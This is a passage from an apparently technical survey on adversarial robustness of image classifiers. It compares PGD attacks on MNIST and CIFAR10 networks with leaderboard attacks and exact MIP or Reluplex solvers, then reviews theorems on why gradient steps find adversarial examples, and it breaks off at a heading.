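The team also invited other researchers to find stronger attacks. In *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), they published the training code for an adversarially trained network, later released its parameters, and kept a leaderboard of attacks. The MNIST challenge accepted submissions until May 2022. The released networks seem to be separately trained copies of those in the original experiments, since their accuracies under similar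 attacks differ slightly.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the released networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. They report accuracy on unperturbed images of 98.53% for MNIST and 87.14% for CIFAR10. The table lists their CIFAR10 result alongside selected leaderboard entries.

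| Network | Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, one run | Nov 2017 | 92.52% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | Nov 2017 | 89.62% |
| MNIST | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Aug 2018 | 88.79% |
| MNIST | Square Attack | Jan 2020 | 88.25% |
| MNIST | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | Feb 2020 | 88.13% |
| MNIST | Guided Local Attack | Aug 2021 | 88.00% |
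| CIFAR10 | PGD, 20 steps, one run | Dec 2017 | 47.04% |
| CIFAR10 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | Aug 2018 | 45.21% |
| CIFAR10 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Aug 2018 | 44.71% |
| CIFAR10 | AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

On MNIST, nearly four years of new attacks lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.62 percentage points more than PGD with 50 restarts. Of the 10,000 test images, the best attack caused errors on 1,053 that the network had classified correctly. PGD with 50 restarts caused 891 such errors, or 85% of the best attack's total, and a single PGD run caused 57%.

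PGD did even better on CIFAR10. The network's accuracy was 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under a single run of PGD, but ten restarts closed more than half of that gap. With those restarts, PGD fooled the network on 97% as many images as AutoAttack did.

These percentages compare PGD with the best known attack, not with the true worst case. Each MNIST entry comes from one submitted set of perturbed images, so combining entries might well lower the accuracy below 88.00%.

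Croce and Hein also tested the claim about losses more directly. On 1,000 test images per data set, they compared PGD at seven fixed step sizes, run for 1,000 steps each, with a variant that halves its step size when progress stalls. On the released MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, the variant reached a higher average loss than fixed-step PGD, which levelled off too low at every step size.

The loss can stop rising before PGD reaches a local maximum. Suppose that the best change to a pixel is 0.203 and that PGD, with steps of 0.01, has reached 0.200. The next step goes to 0.210, the one after returns to 0.200, and the pixel keeps alternating between the two. Each miss is small, but an image has hundreds of pixels, so the misses can add up. Some of the end points in the 2017 experiments may have narrowly missed local maxima in this way, in which case the similar final losses partly reflect a limit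 of the method.

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, produced a result that is harder to reconcile with the idea of a universal adversary. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. In Croce and Hein's tests, one run with 5,000 queries to the network reduced accuracy on the released MNIST network to 88.56%, which is lower than PGD achieved with 50 restarts. This doesn't contradict a conjecture about first-order attacks, but it undermines the assumption that an attacker without gradients is weaker. The assumption holds on the CIFAR10 network, where Square Attack left accuracy at 53.10% and the best gradient attack in the ensemble left it at 44.28%.

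Gradients are useful on the MNIST network too. PGD with Output Diversified Initialization, which changes how the attack chooses its starting points, lowered accuracy slightly below Square Attack's leaderboard entry. This suggests that the uniform random starts, which the 100,000-restart experiment also used, were part of the problem.

For the two released networks, the conjecture was a good approximation, and the later gains were small. It is much less accurate for some networks that other groups trained differently. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR10 network by Pang and colleagues that combines adversarial training with a new training loss. Their variant of PGD reduced accuracy to 57.07% when it maximised cross-entropy, but to 43.50% when it maximised a loss based on differences between the network's scores, with nine runs aimed at nine different wrong labels. Both attacks use only gradients,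 and their results on the released CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues differ by less than half a percentage point. On a version of Pang's network without adversarial training, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% under the other.

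## Gradient attacks measured against exact solutions

Comparing PGD with other attacks can reveal adversarial examples that PGD misses, but not those that every attack misses. Given enough time, an exact solver either finds an adversarial example in the box around an image or proves that there is none. Researchers have used such solvers to measure how often a gradient attack misses adversarial examples at a fixed ε, and how much the attack overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

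### How an exact solver works

Most of these measurements rely on mixed-integer programming. A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints on a list of variables, some of which must be whole numbers. A ReLU network almost fits this form, because everything in it is linear except the ReLU units. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, handle a ReLU unit by adding a binary variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If the unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

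$$y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \ge 0$$

The constraints reproduce the ReLU exactly, because a = 1 forces y = z with z ≥ 0, and a = 0 forces y = 0 with z ≤ 0. The program also restricts the input to the box and requires some wrong label to score higher than the true one. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if there is no solution, the network is robust at that image.

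Many units need no binary variable because they cannot switch within the box. Suppose a unit's input is 2x₁ − x₂ and the image is the point (1, 1), as in the earlier linear example. With ε = 0.3, the unit's input ranges from 0.1 to 1.9, so the unit is always on and y equals z. With ε = 0.4, the range is −0.2 to 2.2, so the unit can switch and the program needs a binary variable. Ranges are harder to compute in later layers, where the inputs to a unit no longer vary independently. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough ranges by treating these inputs as independent, then spend more time only on the units that might still switch.

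One of their MNIST networks has 4,804 ReLU units. At ε = 0.1, all but 121 of them, on average, provably could not switch between on and off. That still leaves 2^121 combinations, or about 10^36. The solver uses branch and bound to avoid trying them all. It first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that it can solve quickly. Any solution to the original problem also satisfies this relaxed program, so if the relaxed program has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver may branch by setting one binary variable to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another. It drops any subproblem whose relaxed program has no solution.

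For example, suppose units A and B both compute max(0, d), where d runs from −1 to 1, and the network outputs A − B. The true output is always 0, but the relaxed program allows an output of 0.5, because at d = 0 it lets A be 0.5 while B is 0. Branching on A's binary variable removes this error. If A is on, it equals d and B is at least d, and if A is off, it equals 0 and B is at least 0. The output cannot exceed 0 in either branch, so the solver never has to branch on B.

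The solver took 3.5 seconds per image on average on the 4,804-unit network and needed no branching for more than 95% of the test images. A PGD-trained network with the same architecture had 546 units that might switch, and the solver took 136 seconds per image on it. Solving time therefore depends more on the number of units that can switch than on the size of the network.

### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

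Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, made an early comparison with exact solutions, using the Reluplex verifier instead of a mixed-integer program. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They took ten test images and targeted each of the nine wrong labels for every image, which gave 90 problems per setting. They used Carlini and Wagner's attack, a gradient method that looks for the smallest change that produces the target label. They then used Reluplex to check whether a smaller change would also work, and narrowed the smallest distance to within 0.001 by binary search.

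In the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 problems on the ordinarily trained network. On these, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the exact average was 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, Reluplex finished 81 problems, and the attack's average distance was 0.211 against an exact average of 0.193. On both networks, the attack was on average within about 12% of the optimum.

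Carlini and colleagues take this as support for the idea of a universal first-order adversary. The average is encouraging, but the attack did much worse in many instances, where the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one it found. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact solutions were 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target label.

In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially led away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a worse local optimum. When the team first moved the image a small step towards the exact solution, gradient descent found it. Small random steps did not help much, so the nearest adversarial example probably had a small basin of attraction.

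Marro and Lombardi later made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale. They trained nine networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters each. They used ordinary training for some, PGD training for others, and PGD training with extra steps that make a network easier to verify for the rest. Their attack combined seven methods, including PGD, FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and random noise, and they kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. They then ran MIPVerify, the solver of Tjeng and colleagues, on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR10 images.

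The pool overestimated the distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR10, averaged over the networks. A faster version of the pool did about as well (4.7% and 2.0%). The faster attacks took about eight hours on a desktop computer, while the main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours on a cluster. Marro and Lombardi released all the adversarial examples as the UG100 dataset, so that others can compare new attacks with the exact optimum as well as with older attacks.

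The errors were also predictable. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances predicted the exact distances with an average R² above 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This helps in estimating robustness, because an attack that always overestimated the distance by 10% would be easy to correct. It helps an attacker less, because correcting the distance does not produce an adversarial example at that distance. Even at an R² of 0.992, the MNIST average, the typical error around the line is about 9% of the spread in the distances.

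These results are for the best of seven attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well PGD performs alone. One attack can succeed where another fails, and the pool's accuracy depended more on which attacks it contained than on how many. Three well-chosen attacks gave an R² of 0.988 on MNIST, while removing FGSM and random noise from the full pool made almost no difference.

### Misses at a fixed ε

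An attack that overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example fails at a fixed ε only when ε lies between the true distance and the estimate. If it always overestimates by 12%, it fails on images whose true distance is between 0.89ε and ε. If the true distances were spread evenly between 0 and ε, it would miss about 11% of the vulnerable images. With a 4% overestimate, it would miss about 4%.

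Tjeng and colleagues directly measured how often PGD misses adversarial examples across all 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained for the ε in its row. The training method minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it does not use PGD. The last column gives PGD's success rate on images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example.

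| ε | Error without attack | Adversarial error by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Share found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the 249 vulnerable images, so its estimate of the adversarial error was 0.27 percentage points too low. That is close enough for most comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 2,285 vulnerable images, and its estimate was almost 10 points too low. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

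More computation would probably have helped PGD. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran it for 200 steps with ten restarts on networks trained with a closely related method. It found adversarial examples for at least 94% of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1, 92% at 0.2 and 94% at 0.3. These percentages are minimums because Gowal and colleagues counted as vulnerable every image that their solver could not settle. Some of the improvement may come from the difference in networks rather than the stronger attack.

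Even this stronger attack left larger gaps on networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with their own method, interval bound propagation. The method passes the range of possible pixel values through the network layer by layer, and trains on the worst scores that the resulting ranges allow. They tested one such network at three values of ε:

| ε | Error without attack | Adversarial error by PGD | Verified upper bound | Share found by PGD |
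|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | at least 79% |
| 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | at least 70% |
| 0.4 | 1.66% | 10.34% | 14.88% | at least 66% |

Some of the gap may come from robust images that the solver could not decide within its time limit, but PGD also sometimes misses adversarial examples that exist. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an 8 that a small convolutional network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. An exhaustive search found a change within the same limit, ε = 0.1, that made the network label it a 2.

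At small ε, PGD solved the inner maximisation on these networks if "solved" means estimating adversarial error well, but not if it means finding a misclassification whenever one exists. It missed some even at ε = 0.1, and at large ε it could miss a substantial share.

### Which adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by the exact distance to their nearest adversarial example and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each group from a single random start. It nearly always succeeded when the distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. They had expected a decline, because more of the box is usually adversarial when the nearest adversarial example is closer, so more starting points should lead to adversarial examples.

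The size of the adversarial region only partly explains why PGD sometimes misses it. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.4, the region covers only 1.6% of the box, yet PGD reaches it from every starting point. PGD misses a small region only when there is another obstacle, such as another local maximum or steps that are too coarse.

Small differences in loss matter most for images whose nearest adversarial example is close to the perturbation limit, because the highest loss in the box is often only slightly above the threshold for misclassification. If an image has a much nearer adversarial example, many local maxima may be above the threshold, so PGD can succeed without finding the highest one.

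Tjeng and colleagues also compared images with the same exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, well below ε for both networks, and found that PGD was less successful on the network trained for the larger ε. They also point out that someone could exploit PGD's decline near ε by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible at distances just below it. The network would appear robust to PGD but remain vulnerable.

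### Networks that a solver can handle

Many of the networks with exact answers are small, and others were trained with methods that make verification easier, so they are not a random sample of the networks people train. This matters most for PGD training itself. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks with PGD and measured an adversarial error of 5.52% with PGD at ε = 0.4. Their solver could not prove any upper bound on the error below 100%, so the exact comparison does not show how many adversarial examples PGD missed there.

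Tjeng and colleagues obtained partial answers for two smaller PGD-trained networks, both with a penalty on large weights. One had only 400 ReLU units, and the solver determined for every test image whether an adversarial example existed at ε = 0.1. The exact adversarial error was 9.74%, and the error under PGD was 9.03%. PGD found 88% of the vulnerable images, close to the 89% for the network trained on upper bounds, so PGD training did not obviously make PGD a worse attack in this case.

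The other was the convolutional network that took 136 seconds per image. PGD gave an adversarial error of 4.10%. The solver could only place the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%, because it had not settled 3% of the images within the limit of 20 minutes per image. PGD may therefore have found anywhere from 50% to 97% of the vulnerable images.

There is some evidence that most unsettled images are robust. For another network, with 500 ReLU units, Tjeng and colleagues could only bound the adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set its smallest weights to zero, including 80% of those in the first layer. Its error without an attack barely changed, but the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%, and the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the two versions have similar adversarial errors, many of the images that timed out on the original were robust. But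 they are different networks, and a similar experiment on a large PGD-trained network might give a different result.

Leaving out unsolved problems can also bias the comparisons of distances. For the ordinary network, Carlini and colleagues' average improvement of 12% over the attack leaves out the 52 of 90 problems on which Reluplex ran out of time. From their averages, we can infer that the attack's mean distance was about 0.078 on those problems, nearly twice the 0.042 on the solved ones, so the problems with the most distant adversarial examples were the most likely to be left out. If we include all 90 and use the best distance found before time ran out, the average improvement falls to 6%. A search that stops early can find only part of the possible improvement, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a better attack.

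Marro and Lombardi similarly excluded cases in which MIPVerify did not reach a proven optimum (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR10). They also had to use networks small enough for the solver, which lowered accuracy. Even with ordinary training, the CIFAR10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of unperturbed images correctly.

Exact solvers can handle some large networks. Tjeng and colleagues ran theirs on a CIFAR10 network with 107,496 ReLU units and reached the time limit on only 0.31% of images at ε = 8/255. This was possible because the network's training had minimised an upper bound on the loss, which left fewer than 2% of the units able to switch between active and inactive under the allowed perturbations. PGD found between 77% and 82% of the vulnerable images on this network. However, the network misclassified 73% of unperturbed images, compared with about 13% for the CIFAR10 network that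 Mądry and colleagues released, so the result is weak evidence about PGD on a network as accurate as the latter.

When time is limited, an exact method can find fewer adversarial examples than a gradient attack. On the 4,804-unit network at ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial optimisation software with GLPK, a slower open-source program. It found enough adversarial examples to establish an adversarial error of at least 3.50%, below the 4.11% that PGD had already established.

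Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid some of these difficulties by changing the network. They restrict its weights and the outputs of its hidden units to a few discrete values, so that a SAT solver can verify it directly. Verification was between 338 and 2,441 times faster than for ordinary networks with the same architecture. However, the result applies to a different kind of network, and Jia and Rinard had to modify PGD training to make these networks robust.

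Exact verification of ordinary networks assumes real-number arithmetic, but a computer runs the network with rounding errors, so one can construct adversarial examples for networks that have passed verification. The upper bounds on adversarial error are therefore less certain than the lower bounds, which rest on actual adversarial examples.

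## Why gradient steps succeed: explanations and theorems

On networks small enough for an exact solver to find the best attack, PGD usually came close to it when ε was small. One explanation, dating back to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, which would make them nearly as easy to attack as a linear classifier.

### How much a linear step can lose

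The argument is simplest for an ℓ2 ball, which contains every change of length at most r. (The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length.) Let g be the gradient of the loss at the original input, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance. After moving a distance s, the slope can differ from its initial value by at most Ms. Adding up these differences along the way gives

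$$\left|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\right| \;\le\; \frac{M}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

The best linear step, which has length r and points along g, raises the loss by at least r‖g‖ − Mr²/2. The loss increases by no more than r‖g‖ + Mr²/2 anywhere in the ball, so this single step reaches a loss within Mr² of the highest loss in the ball.

Suppose that the gradient g has norm 2 and M is 1. At r = 0.1, the linear gain is 0.2 and the shortfall is at most 0.01, or 5% of the gain. At r = 1, the gain is 2 and the shortfall could be as large as 1, or half the gain. The ratio of the maximum shortfall to the gain is Mr/‖g‖, so near-linearity depends on the size of the ball as much as on the network.

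The ℓ∞ box is harder because its corners are far from the centre. With n coordinates, a corner lies at distance ε√n, which is 8.4 for an MNIST image at ε = 0.3. The bound on the shortfall therefore becomes Mnε², compared with a linear gain of ε times the ℓ1 norm of g.

PGD can take many steps, and it stops at a point where the loss does not initially rise in any permitted direction. Another point in the ball can have a higher loss only if the loss curves upwards on the way there. Two points in a ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, so if M bounds the upward curvature, the other point's loss can be higher by at most (M/2)(2r)² = 2Mr². If M is small, all the points where PGD can stop therefore have nearly the same loss, even if they are far apart.

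This could explain much of what Mądry and colleagues saw in 2017. Suppose a loss depends on 710 pixels and ε is 0.3. Ten of the pixels have slope 1, and each of the other 700 adds only 0.001δ² for a change δ. Every run of PGD moves the ten pixels to the same edges, which adds 3 to the loss. It moves each of the 700 to the nearer edge, because a sign step has the same size however small the slope. The 2^700 possible end points all raise the loss by 3.063. Two runs typically end at an angle of about 89 degrees to each other. Halfway between their end points the gain is still about 3.03, compared with an average of 0.02 at a random point in the box.

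Two of their observations don't fit this explanation. The loss sometimes rose where the linear approximation predicts a fall, and FGSM did much worse than PGD on the ordinary CIFAR10 network. So those networks were clearly not close to linear over the whole box.

### Curvature in real networks

Adversarial training itself may make the loss closer to linear. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) cites two 2019 studies of this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around the data. Qin and colleagues linked the failures of training against weak attacks to a highly nonlinear loss near the training examples. Both groups then made networks more robust by penalising curvature or nonlinearity during training.

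If this is right, PGD training helps create the conditions in which PGD works. PGD's success on one network would then be weak evidence that it works on a network trained differently.

For ReLU networks, M is strictly speaking infinite, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses a bound that allows for jumps, under which the error of the linear approximation for a change u is at most ‖u‖ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance. In a wide network, each unit may contribute so little that the jumps hardly matter, but they matter a lot in the two-ReLU example from the first section, where the gradient goes from −4 to 0 to 1 across the interval.

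### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, change the inner problem so that it becomes concave. They remove the boundary of the perturbation set and subtract a penalty that grows with distance. In its simplest form, the attacker maximises

$$L(x+\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2$$

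The loss curves upwards at a rate of at most M, and subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature at the rate γ. If γ is larger than M, the penalised loss curves downwards in every direction. It is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient steps approach quickly.

The loss L = 2d + d²/2, where d is the distance moved along the gradient, curves upwards as sharply as M = 1 allows. With γ = 3, the penalised loss is 2d − d², which peaks at d = 1. With γ = 5, it is 2d − 2d², which peaks at d = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the penalty is too weak to stop the penalised loss from rising without limit.

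The peak of the penalised loss also solves an ordinary inner maximisation, because it has the highest loss in the ℓ2 ball that is centred on the original image and has the peak on its boundary. Any other point in that ball has a penalty no larger than the peak's, so if its loss were higher, its penalised loss would be higher too. But the trainer chooses γ, not the radius, and the radius differs from image to image.

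We can also calculate a minimum for how far this method moves. At the peak, the gradient of the loss has length γ times the distance moved. Its initial length was ‖g‖, and it can't have shrunk by more than M times that distance, so the distance is at least ‖g‖/(γ + M). As γ decreases towards M, this lower bound approaches ‖g‖/(2M), which is 1 in the running example.

Below that radius, PGD without any penalty cannot get stuck either, if it takes ordinary gradient steps in an ℓ2 ball. The gradient is never zero inside such a ball, so the maximum loss lies on the surface, and PGD can stop only at a surface point where the gradient points straight outwards. Subtracting (M/2)‖δ‖² from the loss gives a concave function. Its gradient at the stopping point still points outwards, because the loss gradient there is longer than Mr, so the function is no higher anywhere else in the ball. The subtracted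 term is constant on the surface, so the stopping point also has the highest loss on the surface, and therefore in the whole ball.

If ‖g‖ = 2 and M = 1, every local maximum is global for any r below 1, although a single step might lose almost half of the gain when r is close to 1. This guarantee does not hold for the ℓ∞ box. In the example with 710 pixels, adding a small linear term to each of the 700 weak terms would leave many local maxima with slightly different losses.

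The argument needs a smooth loss, so Sinha and colleagues replace ReLU units with ELUs (exponential linear units), which leave positive inputs unchanged but curve gradually towards −1 for negative ones. Smoothness alone does not avoid the hardness theorems, because a smooth network could approximate the steep step functions in their proofs. However, M would then be very large and the guaranteed radius very small.

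They tested the method on a convolutional network for MNIST, using 15 gradient steps for each inner problem. They subtracted γ times the full squared distance from the loss, with γ about 0.37, which lowered the second derivative by 0.74 in every direction. The penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They suggest checking this with the second derivatives of the loss at each training image, although this could miss sharper curvature nearby.

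For those images, the method solves the inner problem in the strictest sense because it reaches the highest loss. No other result in this section does this for a trained network with at least 99% accuracy on unperturbed test images. However, the guarantee holds only for small perturbations. Larger ones require a smaller γ, and the inner problem is then no longer concave. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their method becomes a heuristic like the others in that case. It matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones.

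### Three steps for random networks

M is hard to calculate for a large trained network, but for a network with random weights one can prove what the output, gradient and curvature will typically be. In these theorems the network has a single output, whose sign is the label. Since there is no correct label to compare it with, an adversarial example is a small change to the input that flips the sign.

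Even a random linear function has adversarial examples close to its inputs. Let f(x) = w·x, where x has d coordinates and length √d, and each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The weight vector w then has length close to 1. The output would be about √d if w pointed along x, but two random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the output is typically only about 1. A step of length about 1 along w, in the direction that moves the output towards zero, is therefore enough to flip its sign. For d = 10,000, that step is 1% of the length of x.

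Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extend this to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Their argument has three steps, each of which holds with high probability over the random weights:

1. The output at the original input is small, at most some constant a in absolute value.
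2. The gradient of the output there is large, with norm at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

Along a straight line in the direction of the initial gradient, or in the opposite direction, the output therefore changes at a rate of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. After a distance of 2a/C, it has changed by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign has flipped. For instance, if a = 1 and C = 2, the step has length 1 and the rate is at least 4/3, which is enough to flip the sign of an output of at most 1.

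In the third step, which is the hard one, Daniely and Mehalel bound the change in the gradient by a product of three factors. The first is how much the layers can stretch a vector, and the second is how much the slopes of the units change between the two points. Both stay below a constant. The last depends on the largest entry of the gradient, which shrinks as the image gets larger because the gradient spreads over more coordinates.

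The proof bounds the stretching using the fact that a convolution acts on each spatial frequency separately, which breaks one huge random matrix into many small blocks. Each block is very unlikely to stretch any vector by more than a constant factor, and adding up the small probabilities of failure bounds the chance that any block does.

By the theorem, a single gradient step of constant length flips the sign with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of the step relative to that of the input is of order 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Even on a random linear function, no attack can succeed with a perturbation of smaller order.

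### What earlier theorems covered

Daniely and Schacham had started this line of work in 2020 with ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Later papers relaxed the conditions:

| Result | Depth | Units | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers | smooth or ReLU | below exponential in d; for ReLU, also at least about d log² d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | any fixed depth | ReLU | narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest |
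| Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* | two or more layers | nearly any | no upper limit |
| Daniely and Mehalel | any fixed depth, convolutional | smooth, not ReLU | must not grow much from layer to layer |

For smooth two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues estimate that the gradient has norm of order 1 and changes at a rate of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The M defined above is therefore about 1/√d, so a single step of length 1 loses a fraction of roughly 1/√d of the gain, or about 1% for d = 10,000. The approximation stays good until the perturbation is about as long as the input, where they say the landscape "might be very complicated".

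ReLU networks with more layers needed a different proof because their gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues track how a small ball around the input changes as it passes through the layers, and show that few enough units switch for the gradient to stay almost constant. Their theorem concerns the limit of very wide layers, and the proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. Even with C = 1, one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, the narrowest layer would need more than 10^201 units, so no such network qualifies. The true requirement is probably far milder, and Bubeck and colleagues report experiments in which gradient attacks also work on random networks with several layers.

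Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows fast enough with d, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu remove the upper limit on width by proving less about the landscape. They show only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient direction. This direction depends on the same random weights as the output, which complicates the proof. But it depends on them only through a few projections, so they hold those projections fixed and treat the rest of the weights as freshly drawn.

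All of these theorems prove that a gradient step finds a misclassification, counting any flipped sign as one, at a radius where almost every input has an adversarial example. This is weaker than proving that the step finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. A proof that covers a whole neighbourhood, such as Bubeck and colleagues', also implies that the step comes close to the largest possible change in the output. Montanari and Wu's result does not imply this, since a better direction might exist.

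### From random to trained networks

A network with random weights is untrained and classifies no better than chance. Adversarial training also works directly against the first two steps of the argument. If a trained network gives every point near an image the same label, its output there must be large, its gradient must be small, or its gradient must change quickly. The theorems on random networks therefore can't explain why PGD rarely finds an adversarial example near such an image, or show whether one exists when PGD fails to find it.

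Networks might stay nearly linear after training even if their outputs do not stay small, and near-linearity would be enough for PGD to do well. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks are nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a result showing that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable to small perturbations, but it assumes at most about √d training examples, which is 28 for MNIST-sized images.

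The sizes of the perturbations are another obstacle. Sinha and colleagues give the average length of an MNIST image as 9.21. At ε = 0.3, a corner of the box is 8.4 from the image, almost the length of the image itself and well outside the region where even a random network is nearly linear. On CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, the corner is only 1.7 away, about 6% of the length of an image whose pixels are around half brightness (about 28). This may partly explain why PGD's results varied less between runs on CIFAR10 than on MNIST, and why later attacks improved on PGD less on CIFAR10.

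### Linear networks: where to start

The other theorems in this section are about the individual steps of PGD. In *Understanding the Convergence of Adversarial Training for Overparameterized Linear Neural Networks*, Thaker (2019) studies networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear units such as ReLUs, so the output s is a linear function of the input. Thaker proves that with the quadratic loss ½(s − y)², PGD reaches a global maximum if it starts at the original input.

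If s₀ is the output at the original input, an attack can move the output anywhere between s₀ − b and s₀ + b, for some amount b. The loss is lowest where the output equals the label y and rises on both sides. If s₀ is above y, the gradient pushes the output up to s₀ + b, which is the point in the range farthest from y and so has the highest loss. A random start may put the output on the other side of y, and PGD then climbs to the lower of the two loss peaks.

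Unlike the theorems on random networks, this theorem applies to any weights, including trained ones. It needs an exception for a network that fits the label exactly, because the gradient at the original input is then zero and PGD never moves. It also proves that PGD reaches the highest loss, which is the strictest sense of "solved".

An attack that reaches the highest quadratic loss can still miss an adversarial example. Suppose that the label is +1, that the network classifies by the sign of its output, and that s₀ = 1.2 and b = 1.3. PGD from the original input raises the output to 2.5, where the loss is 1.125 and the classification is still correct. At the other end of the range, the output is −0.1 and the classification is wrong, but the loss is only 0.605. Quadratic loss also penalises outputs above +1, so maximising it can move the output away from the decision boundary.

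Thaker also finds that random starts become less reliable as training goes on. Under some assumptions about the data, they reach the global maximum with high probability for a random network. As the network learns to fit the label, s₀ approaches y, and more random starts fall on the wrong side. In an experiment with 100-dimensional data, 50 random starts ended close together at first but farther apart as training went on.

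A random start that misses the global maximum ends at the other peak, which is lower by 2b|s₀ − y|, or 0.52 in the example above. Unless b grows, this gap shrinks to zero as the network fits the label, so missing the global maximum becomes less of a problem.

### Reaching a local maximum quickly

If the network has nonlinear units, a theorem has to rule out slow progress and saddle points. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) does this for a two-layer network with random weights and softplus units, which compute log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU. The result holds for a quadratic loss and a small ℓ2 ball, provided that the output never equals the target in the ball.

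With high probability, the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so every step that stays inside raises the loss by at least a minimum amount, and PGD soon reaches the surface. The surface has no saddle points where PGD could get stuck. With step size η, PGD gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in a number of steps of order 1/η². Halving that distance requires either dividing the step size by 4 and taking up to 16 times as many steps, or reducing the step size along the way.

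This alone does not prove that the inner maximisation is "solved" in any of the four senses, because a local maximum may be much lower than the global one. Deng and colleagues rely on the 2017 observation that local maxima have similar losses. Their partial explanation is that the maxima lie closer together when the inputs, and therefore the perturbations, are scaled down.

In Bubeck and colleagues' setting, the local maximum is probably also the global one, because the output is nearly linear in the input. The output never crosses the target, so raising the loss means pushing the output in one direction. If their curvature estimate holds throughout the ball, then for large d the radius is far below ‖g‖/(2M), which is small enough to guarantee that the local maximum is global.

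The network is still very different from a trained one. Its weights are random, and the number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), which is about 17 million for an MNIST image, ignoring constant factors.

### A reflected loss

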